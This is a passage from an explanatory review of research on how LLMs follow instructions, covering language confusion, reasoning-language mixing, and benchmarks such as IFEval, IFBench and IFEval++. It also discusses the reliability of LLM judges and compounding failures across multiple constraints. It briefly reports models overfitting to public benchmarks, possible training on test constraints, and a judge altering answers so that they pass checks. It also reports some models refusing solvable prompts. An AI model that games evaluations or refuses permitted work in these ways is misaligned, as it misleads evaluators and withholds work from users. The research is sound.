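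This is good evidence that those neurons help cause the problem, but editing them is a weak substitute for multilingual training. The edit raised Italian from 39.8% to 95.3% but Korean only from 23.5% to 40.3%. Nie and colleagues describe the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages, but the edited model came within five points of the multilingual model in only three of the 14. Choosing the neurons also required that multilingual model, which had already largely solved the problem.

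### Off-target translation

Before chatbots were common, translation researchers used the term "off-target translation" for cases where a system told to translate into one language produces another. Marchisio and colleagues note that this typically affects systems trained mainly on translations to and from English, when users ask for a language pair that the training didn't include. Llama, whose instruction training was also mostly in English, failed in a similar way.

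Other researchers found that models fine-tuned on English data sometimes kept writing English when asked for another language, and called this "source language hallucination". An off-target translation, meaning one in the wrong language, can still fully convey the original to someone who reads that language. The name alone is not evidence that a model that uses the wrong language also tends to invent content. To show that, a study would have to find more invented content in off-target translations than in translations into the right language.

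Results on math problems also count against a close link. In the tests of reasoning models below, some small models give more correct answers after they abandon the requested language. But an answer with a correct final number can still contain invented content, so these results are weak evidence about translation.

### Prompts that mix languages

Many bilingual users mix two languages in one message. They might paste in an English draft and ask in Korean for edits, or write an English sentence with a few Korean nouns. They seldom say which language they want the answer in. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and users specified the output language in only 45.

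The OLA benchmark tests whether models can infer which language a user expects when a prompt mixes two. The simple prompts use the grammar of one language and a few nouns from the other, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The expected answer is in English, the language of the grammar. In the complex prompts, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. A summary should be in the language of the instruction, but an edited draft should stay in the language of the draft. Native speakers confirmed these expectations, and for more than 90% of prompts they said a reply in the other language would bother them enough to name the language next time or ask for a new answer.

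When the simple prompts called for Korean, the models almost always used it. When they called for English, Gemini 3 Pro used it only 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24.4%. The older Qwen 2.5 did better, at 75.2%. GPT-5.1 did even worse on English sentences with Chinese nouns (8.8%) or Indonesian nouns (16.9%). The early Llama models had the opposite problem and usually answered everything in English. Developers have since trained models to use other languages when appropriate, and may have overcorrected.

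The models appear to rely on superficial cues. They were more likely to answer in Korean when more of the characters were Korean or when the last word was Korean. Telling them to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse. They usually answered in the language they had chosen, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong one.

These may not count as failures to follow an instruction, because the prompt doesn't specify a language for the answer. GPT-4o wrote the mixed-language prompts by inserting foreign nouns into ordinary sentences, and real bilingual users may mix languages differently. Someone who puts Korean nouns in an English question can presumably read at least some Korean, so a Korean answer is a smaller failure than an English answer to someone who knows no English.

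The models also used words from languages that were not in the prompt. When the answer was supposed to be in Korean, an average of 5.4% of responses contained a sentence in an unrelated language, and 2.5% contained stray characters. In one answer, OLMo 3.1 wrote part of the word for "colonialism" in Russian letters and part in Korean letters.

### Reasoning in another language

The text that reasoning models write before they answer often changes language even when the answer doesn't. Many users never see this text, but the change matters a great deal to those who want to check the model's work or have told it to reason in their language.

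Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this language mixing to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They gave models 500 math problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, mixed in English on 8.8% of them. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family also trained with reinforcement learning, did so on 77.4%. Most switches were brief, and only 4.3% of QwQ's tokens were in English.

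This probably happens because this kind of training rewards a correct final answer regardless of the language of the steps. Li and colleagues compared successive versions of another model and found that mixing increased during training. Attempts that mixed languages also tended to earn higher rewards than single-language attempts at the same problem, so the training reinforced them. The effect varies a lot, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages on 10.9% of the problems, barely more than the 8.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training.

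*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports a more drastic version, in which a model's reasoning gradually reverts to the language that dominated its pretraining. In *Think Natively* (2025), a small model trained without a reward for using the right language became more accurate but answered every question in English.

Forcing a model to use one language can reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues blocked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on Chinese math problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction made the model more accurate on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, probably because it had seen most questions of that kind in Chinese.

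How much accuracy a model loses depends on which language it has to reason in. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested 15 languages and found that restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters notably improved accuracy. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier findings that the loss is greatest for languages with less training data. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that reasoned in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean usually did better than models that reasoned in one language.

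Developers can also reward a model for staying in one language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), such a reward kept a 7-billion-parameter model's language stable during training. Its math scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted the drop to make the output easier to read.

Small reasoning models can also abandon the requested language in the final answer, especially on hard problems. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in one of eight languages and gave them math problems at four levels of difficulty. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the two easiest levels:

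| Language | Answers in that language, school level | Answers in that language, university level | Correct, school level | Correct, university level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 98.1% | 0.5% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 85.3% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

The model's accuracy rose from 4.5% on the easier problems to 35.7% on the harder ones, apparently because it had switched to a language in which it reasons better. The two levels use different problems, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the switch, but such a large rise on harder problems is hard to explain otherwise.

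Larger models may avoid this. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when told to, but at least 90% of its final answers were in the requested language for each of the eight languages, even on the hardest problems. A user who reads only the answer would not see that the reasoning was in the wrong language.

### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is to name the language in a separate sentence. Current models then nearly always use it for most of the answer. Other remedies mainly help with weaker models, stray words in another language, and prompts that imply the language without naming it.

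Lowering the temperature reduces the chance of picking an unlikely token. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

In an example by Marchisio and colleagues, the text so far is "the quick brown" and the candidates for the next word include "fox" and the Chinese word for fox. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 reduces the Chinese word's probability from 14.1% to 3.3%. It also removes the word from the nucleus, the set of candidates the software can pick from.

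The table compares this with other remedies. The scores are line-level pass rates except where noted.

| Remedy | Model | Language in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0 (word-level) | Command R | implied | 86.5% | 97.2% |
| One example in the prompt | Command R | named | 68.1% | 82.9% |
| One example in the prompt | Command R | implied | 98.6% | 68.3% |
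| Five examples in the prompt | Command R, pretrained only | named | 1.1% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning with 10% non-English examples | Command R, pretrained only | implied | 86.2% | 98.3% |
| Preference training after that, half of it multilingual | same | named | 78.2% | 89.4% |
| 100 neurons switched off (share of correct lines) | Llama 3 8B | implied | 35.7% | 77.8% |

Temperature mainly affects stray words in the wrong language. Command R's line-level rate on prompts that named a language stayed between 64% and 68% across all the temperature and nucleus settings that Marchisio and colleagues tried. This makes sense if the model prefers English from the start, because a lower temperature only strengthens that preference.

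Examples in the prompt help most when the model would otherwise do the wrong task. The pretrained Command R often translated an instruction instead of carrying it out, and giving it five examples helped. But a single example made the fine-tuned Command R much worse at answering in the user's language, perhaps because the example was in a different language.

Training fixes more, but it can damage other abilities. Choo and colleagues compared four training methods on their small models, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Two were forms of preference training, called DPO and ORPO. Their own method, TLPO, changes the model only at the confusion point. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there, checks which ones lead to the wrong language, and moves probability from those tokens to the others. The adjustment for token i is:

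Aᵢ = pᵢ × (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

Rᵢ is the token's reward, which is higher if the token stays in the right language; μ is the probability-weighted average reward; and Z keeps the total size of the adjustments constant. Because each adjustment is proportional to pᵢ, the acceptable tokens keep roughly the same relative odds.

| Training | Answers with no wrong-language words, English allowed | Accuracy on other tests | Answers with no wrong-language words, English not allowed | Accuracy on other tests |
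|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated errors when English was allowed, but it lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. It increased errors when English wasn't allowed, perhaps because the example answers contained English words. TLPO did best on both measures of language and lost the least accuracy, though it still lost about two points when English wasn't allowed. Choo and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for answers free of language confusion, but left it out of the comparison because the answers kept getting shorter.

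Preference training also helps somewhat with mixed-language prompts. Oh and colleagues trained OLMo 3.1 on 1,079 pairs of answers, one in the expected language and one not. Its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on English sentences with Korean nouns, and from 32.5% to 49.1% with Chinese nouns, which weren't in the training data. Adding a rule to the prompt produced a much larger gain for Gemini 3 Pro, raising its rate with Korean nouns from 21.7% to 96.5%. The same rule lowered Qwen 2.5's rate from 75.2% to 26.0%, so such a rule is worth testing on each model before use.

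## How instruction-following is tested

A verifier applies the same rule every time, but it can only check what someone has written code for. For other instructions, a test can use an LLM judge, which can assess almost any instruction but makes mistakes, even on simple counts.

### IFEval

The best-known test scored by a program is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023). It has 541 prompts that use 25 types of constraint. Some types set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require or forbid certain words, specify the language, ban commas, or require capital letters, a title, JSON or a fixed closing phrase.

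To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues added one to three random constraints to a simple request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, so that a tested model couldn't do well just by knowing one phrasing. Then they checked every prompt by hand.

Many of IFEval's constraints include a marker that makes them easy to check. For example, a prompt that asks for three paragraphs may also tell the model to separate them with three asterisks. The verifier splits the text at the asterisks, so a greeting on its own line doesn't count as a paragraph. Word limits are given as "at least", "at most" or "around" a number. This leaves out exact word counts, which are much harder for models, and is probably part of the reason scores are so high.

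One of the prompts asks for a haiku about a yacht. The answer has to be entirely in Italian, with at least four uses of the letter "n" and no commas. Suppose a model replies:

> Certo, ecco l'haiku:  
> Vento sull'onda  
> lo yacht bianco scivola  
> verso il tramonto

In English, this means "Sure, here's the haiku: wind on the wave, the white yacht glides toward the sunset." IFEval runs three verifiers on it:

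- The language verifier identifies the text as Italian, so the reply passes.
- The letter verifier finds an "n" in "vento", "onda", "bianco" and "tramonto". That makes four, so the reply passes.
- The comma verifier finds a comma after "Certo", so the reply fails.

The haiku itself has no commas, and a user might well be happy with it. IFEval has a "loose" score for cases like this. It checks the original reply and seven edited versions, made by applying one or more of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it. Deleting the first line removes the comma, so this reply passes.

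None of the verifiers checks for a haiku or a yacht, so an Italian sentence about trains could pass all three.

IFEval gives four scores, because it counts results by prompt or by constraint, and strictly or loosely. The score by prompt is the all-constraints pass rate, and the score by constraint is the per-constraint pass rate. Zhou and colleagues tested two models in 2023:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
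|---|---|---|
| By prompt, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| By prompt, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| By constraint, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| By constraint, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

Loose scoring corrects some errors but introduces others. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 300 words and no commas, and the reply has 305 words, with its only comma in a ten-word opening line. The full reply is long enough, and the version without its first line has no commas. Loose scoring therefore marks both constraints as met, although no single version meets both.

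Some of IFEval's prompts are also faulty. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, describe several:

- One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its verifier requires fewer than six, so a model that obeys the prompt fails.
- One tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas.
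- One asks for exactly six asterisks but shows seven.
- One asks for the "#" symbol at least four times, but the verifier could only count letters.

Dong and colleagues corrected these prompts and tested newer models. Under strict scoring, GPT-5 followed every instruction in 95.9% of the prompts, and the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 92.1%. These scores are so close to 100% that IFEval is no longer much use for determining which leading model follows instructions best.

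### Unfamiliar constraints

A high IFEval score might mean that a model can follow constraints in general, or only that it has practiced IFEval's 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to tell these apart. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as:

- write two statements for every question;
- put every Nth word in French;
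- make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before;
- start each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

Pyatkin and colleagues took some of the ideas for constraints from users and wrote others themselves. They added most of the constraints to unpublished requests from real chatbot conversations, so that models couldn't have seen the prompts in training. People then checked that each constraint suited its request.

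Models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they learned those constraints without learning to follow others. But the gap alone doesn't prove this, because many of IFBench's constraints are harder. For example, starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet is harder than avoiding commas, which is one of IFEval's constraints.

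Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a version of Tülu on 29 new constraint types and varied how many of IFEval's own types they added. IFEval scores were highest when the training included all 25, but the number made less difference to IFBench scores. Models trained on different numerical ranges from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the same ranges. But some skill carried over to new constraints. Training on both sets raised the model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, although none of IFBench's 58 types were in the training data.

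IFBench also has a version in which the user asks the model to rewrite its earlier answer to meet the constraint. A small Qwen model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained passed 71.7% of these prompts but only 45.9% of the ordinary ones. Editing finished text to meet a constraint may be easier than writing new text that meets it.

Scores have risen a lot since 2025. The top three scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published the other models' scores in May 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those models.

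| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium reasoning) | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

These scores don't track general ability closely. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the same on Artificial Analysis' overall index but about 20 points apart on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put most of their effort into coding and tool use, and that precise instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product.

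Models may also differ in how they respond when a constraint conflicts with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many models, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, prioritize the recipe over the constraint. A low score can therefore partly reflect a tendency to favor useful answers, though it isn't clear whether this explains Claude's results.

IFBench's constraints and verifiers are now public too, so developers can train on them directly. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may come from training on the test's own constraint types, which is the problem IFBench was meant to expose.

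### Rubrics and judges

No short program can decide whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. For constraints like this, researchers usually break the prompt into a rubric and ask a judge each question. Take the prompt "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in a friendly tone, compare it to cooking, and stay under 150 words." A rubric for it could be:

1. Does the answer explain photosynthesis?
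2. Could a ten-year-old follow it?
3. Is the tone friendly?
4. Does it compare photosynthesis to cooking?
5. Is it under 150 words?

The judge gets the prompt, the answer and the questions, and replies yes or no to each question. Unlike IFEval, this rubric also covers whether the answer addresses the request itself, so a friendly 100-word answer about trains would fail the first question.

Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how specific to make the questions. Two judges could easily disagree about whether a tone is friendly. They would agree more often about whether the answer uses contractions and addresses the reader as "you", but an answer can do both and still sound unfriendly.

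The main tests of this kind differ in their constraints and graders. FollowBench has 820 instructions and, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), covers five types of constraint: content, situation, style, format and example. It adds constraints in steps to make prompts harder, and strong language models grade the answers.

InFoBench relies most heavily on rubrics. According to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test, InFoBench splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, an average of 4.5 per instruction. An LLM judge then decides whether the model's answer meets each one.

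ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions written by people, and its grading combines rules with GPT-4. It also tests how constraints fit together. Dong and colleagues list four ways:

- "and", where all the conditions apply at once;
- "chain", where one step follows another, such as summarizing a letter and then translating the summary;
- "selection", where the right response depends on a condition, such as apologizing if the letter is a complaint and thanking the writer if it isn't;
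- "nested", where one of these structures contains another.

A simple rubric is misleading for selection instructions, where the input determines which instructions apply. For example, a prompt might tell the model to thank the writer of a letter unless the letter is a complaint. If it is a complaint, the rubric's question about thanking the writer shouldn't count, so the grader first has to work out which questions apply.

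*AdvancedIF* (2025), a test from researchers at Meta, uses rubrics written by human experts. It extends the method to conversations with several turns and to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

### How often judges are right

At best, LLM judges agree with people nearly all the time. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with the same 795 prompts in 23 languages, using programs to check constraints such as length and keywords, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge constraints such as style and tone. In a sample of Claude's scores, it agreed with people 97.3% of the time for widely used languages like English and Chinese, 95.2% for a middle group, and 94.6% for languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Telugu.

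High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every answer is good. GPT-4o scored above 95% on style and tone in English. If people would have passed 95% of its answers, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 95% of the time without detecting any failures. The agreement rates would be more informative if Liu and colleagues had reported them separately for answers that people failed.

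The judge matters less for MaXIFE's main result, that models follow instructions less well in languages with less training data. The five models averaged 78.7% in the best-resourced languages and 62.0% in the least-resourced. GPT-4o scored 86.2% in English and 39.5% in Quechua. These are "loose" scores, a term MaXIFE uses differently from IFEval. MaXIFE's loose score gives partial credit for near misses, while its strict score counts anything less than full credit as zero.

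In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a much harder test for judges. They collected 820 answers to English writing prompts. Each prompt had two to ten constraints, combining hard constraints, such as a word count, with a required topic or tone. Of the answers, 391 met every constraint and 429 contained a violation that the researchers had created deliberately.

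GPT-4.1, given two examples and asked for a single verdict on each answer, passed 347 of the 429 bad answers. Su and colleagues then tried other ways of using the same model:

| Method | Bad answers passed (of 429) | Good answers failed (of 391) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict, two examples | 347 | 2 | 57.4% |
| Step-by-step prompt, tuned automatically | 41 | 173 | 73.8% |
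| Debate between three roles | 117 | 60 | 78.4% |
| Separate verdict on each constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.1% |
| Separate verdicts, with code for hard constraints | 23 | 18 | 95.0% |

Changing the prompt between the first and second methods made the same model go from passing most bad answers to failing almost half of the good ones, which shows how unstable a judge can be. Checking constraints separately helped, which supports using rubrics. Adding code helped even more, mainly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

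In all 23 cases where the last method passed a bad answer, GPT-4.1 had changed the answer while copying it into the program, and the changed text met the constraints. A fixed verifier like IFEval's avoids this error because it checks the answer directly.

The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put constraints in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 prompts. For example, it treated topics as hard constraints and wrote code that checked whether a text about education contained the word "education". Its verdicts were correct only 60.4% of the time.

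Newer judges would probably do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The test also contains far more subtle violations than ordinary answers do, so it doesn't estimate how often a judge errs in normal use. Its correct verdicts come from how Su and colleagues built the answers, not from a panel of human graders. Still, the results suggest that a program should check word limits and required words even when a judge grades everything else, as in ComplexBench and MaXIFE.

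### Cousin prompts

Most tests give the model each prompt in only one form. A user who asks for a blog post of at least 400 words might just as easily have asked for around 450, and would expect the model to manage both. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to measure this. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, they used a language model to write nine "cousins", three of each kind:

- a rewording, which asks for the same thing in other words;
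- a distractor, which adds an extra condition that the verifier ignores, such as a blank line between paragraphs;
- a reconfiguration, which changes a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

Dong and colleagues used a second model to check each cousin for contradictions and for mismatches with the verifier, whose code they included in the model's prompt. When they tested the model on 900 prompts with deliberate errors, it caught 898.

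Their main measure is reliable@k. If rⱼ is 1 when the model's answer to the jth cousin passes and 0 when it fails, then for one group of k prompts:

reliable@k = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The model scores 1 on a group of k prompts only if it passes all of them, and its overall score is the average over all groups. For IFEval++, k is 10, since each group contains the original prompt and its nine cousin prompts. With k = 1, the measure is the ordinary IFEval score.

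Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. For four of them, they also ran each original prompt ten times and recorded how often all ten answers passed:

| Model | Original prompt once | All ten cousins | Original prompt ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
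| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | not tested |

Even GPT-5, the most reliable model, failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval to 7th on IFEval++.

Any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to pass ten times in a row, so part of the drop isn't caused by the changes to the prompts. The last column roughly shows how much. Llama lost 6.5 points when it had to pass the same prompt ten times and 21.1 points when it had to pass ten cousins. Qwen3 8B lost 16.6 and 28.8 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated runs used random sampling and the cousin runs always used the most likely token.

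If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in a group about 66% of the time. It actually did so 78.4% of the time, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain groups. One weak spot was writing entirely in capital letters, where six leading models passed 79.7% of individual prompts but only 38.7% of full groups. For adding a title, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%.

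Some cousins are harder than others. A distractor gives the model more to do, and a reconfiguration can replace an easy length with a hard one. Only rewordings keep the task the same, and they lowered pass rates the least. GPT-5 passed an original prompt and all three of its rewordings 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for distractors and 88.7% for reconfigurations. Even small changes in a number can affect the result, though. When Dong and colleagues varied the word limits for Qwen3 8B in steps of ten, the model in many cases passed at "at most 600" but failed at "at most 610".

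Asking the model whether it will succeed doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues asked two small Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, their confidence in following a prompt, and the ratings predicted success little better than chance. When a verifier is available, generating several answers and keeping one that passes works better. With three tries per prompt, Qwen3 4B beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-try score of 71.0% on full groups.

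### When only the wording changes

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, separated wording from difficulty more cleanly than IFEval++. They wrote 100 short factual tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They varied only the sentence that stated the length, keeping the task, the length and the verifier the same. They ran 13 models three times on each version and left the two Gemini models out of the main results because of problems with their saved outputs.

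| Wording (N is the required number) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

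The results for the fifth and last wordings come from a second run, in which the plain "exactly N words" version scored 49.2%, almost the same as in the first run.

Negative wording can't be the only explanation for the differences in scores. "Do not fail to" is a double negative, and it did as well as the plain version. Zhan and colleagues also tested positive wordings on nine of the models. The plain version scored 54.9%, a longer version scored 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end of the sentence ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") scored 36.7%, only 2.9 points higher than "Avoid using any number of words other than N" with the same models.

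Confusing instructions don't fully explain the results either. Five people read wordings from the study, and at least 90% of their judgments on each wording were that it required exactly N words. They agreed unanimously on both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models passed the second 12.2 points less often. However, five readers is a small group, and some of the wordings are unnatural sentences that few users would write, such as "Use no word count except 8".

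The wording also changed which model scored highest. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording, but with "Use no word count except N" it fell to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models that weren't tied under either wording, 24.1% swapped places. A ranking based on one wording can therefore partly reflect how well each model handles that wording. The rankings may also differ from what users would see because, for example, GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off.

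Zhan and colleagues found similar effects with other constraints. When models had to use a keyword exactly once, the pass rate was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". In most of the extra failures, the models left the keyword out, perhaps because they read the instruction as a ban on the word. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the gap was smaller, with pass rates of 89.4% for the positive instruction and 80.6% for "avoid".

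For JSON the order reversed, with "avoid" doing best at 20.6% and the positive version scoring 13.1%. These rates are far below the 97% or more that Purpura and colleagues found with a more lenient verifier. Zhan and colleagues required the entire reply to be valid JSON with exactly the requested fields, and nearly all the failures were replies that the program couldn't read as JSON. Models often put JSON inside a marked code block, which some of IFEval's prompts allow. If that caused many of the failures, a user who copied the JSON by hand might not have noticed a problem.

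## Why several instructions at once are harder than one

A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will still fail many prompts that contain several. If breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking the others, the chance of meeting them all is the product of the separate chances. For seven constraints that is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To meet all seven in 90% of its answers, the model would have to meet each one about 98.5% of the time.

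Adding constraints can also make each one harder to meet. Vasileva measured both effects by giving 15 models prompts with one to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types, and checking every answer with programs. Averaged over the models, the rate for a prompt with k constraints was close to:

per-constraint pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each additional constraint therefore cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight, and with 11, fewer than 2% of answers met them all.

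The first four columns of figures are per-constraint pass rates:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Number at which under half of answers met them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

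GPT-5.5, the best model, met every constraint in fewer than half of its answers when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models had already fallen below half by three constraints.

These limits depend on which constraints are used. Vasileva's include some that few users would ask for, such as numbers that add up to a given total. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) used 15 of IFEval's constraint types and left out those that models usually failed. Each of its 216 writing tasks was given with one to ten constraints, so that only the number of constraints changed. In one set of answers, 57.4% met every constraint when there were five, and 21.3% did when there were ten, although the models were older than most of Vasileva's.

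Some of the decline in Vasileva's per-constraint rates comes from refusals and output limits rather than from the difficulty of meeting several constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed. Claude 4.7 Opus had apparently been running out of tokens, since it rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384. But the Llama models refused less than 1% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B still fell from 62.4% to 43.0% at eight constraints. Something other than refusals must make each constraint harder to meet when there are others.

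### Do failures multiply?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each constraint multiply, but the averages don't seem to fit this. If a model met each of eight constraints 41% of the time, independently, it would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The actual figure is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Averaging over strong and weak models explains part of the gap. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 2%. Their average is 41%, but the first would meet all eight constraints about 17% of the time and the second almost never, so they would average more than 8%. The same calculation using the actual rate of each of Vasileva's 15 models gives an average of about 1.5%, which is much closer to 5.7% but still only about a quarter of it.

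The rest of the gap must come from within the models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints when given six at once. If its failures were independent, 40% of its answers would have met all six, but at least half did. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the same calculation gives 33%, and again at least half of the answers met them all.

One likely reason is that some prompts contain only easy constraints. Another is that a single problem can make an answer fail nearly every constraint, as when the model refuses or stops before it reaches the essay. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual constraints, and 22.4% of its answers met every constraint in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 46.4% and 12.4%. Prompts with more constraints count for more in the first rate, so DeepSeek's matching rates are partly a coincidence, but they suggest that it usually met either all of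 the constraints or very few.

Vasileva's evidence for independence is a direct measurement of how often pairs of constraints fail together. For constraints A and B, the correlation is:

φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of answers that broke constraints A and B, and p_AB is the share that broke both. A φ of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. Over 601 pairs, φ averaged 0.067. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, φ was 0.501 between an exact sentence count and a requirement that the sentences' first letters spell a word. A five-letter word needs five sentences, so an answer with six sentences breaks both constraints.

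An average correlation of 0.067 is small, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. If each constraint had a 41% pass rate and every pair had that correlation, then under a standard model of correlated trials (the beta-binomial), all eight would hold about 0.5% of the time, roughly six times as often as with no correlation. Vasileva also took the median φ across models for each pair, which limited the influence of the minority of models that often refused.

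Multiplication explains why the all-constraints rate falls so much faster than the per-constraint rate, but it predicts too low an all-constraints rate. A developer who needs a forecast would do better to measure complete answers. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to the all-constraints rate for up to nine constraints and used it to predict the rate for ten, with an average error of three percentage points.

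### Understanding a constraint and keeping to it

Many of the failures are near misses. Subtracting the pass rate from Vasileva's graded score gives a rough measure of how often a model attempts a constraint without fully meeting it:

gap = average graded score − pass rate

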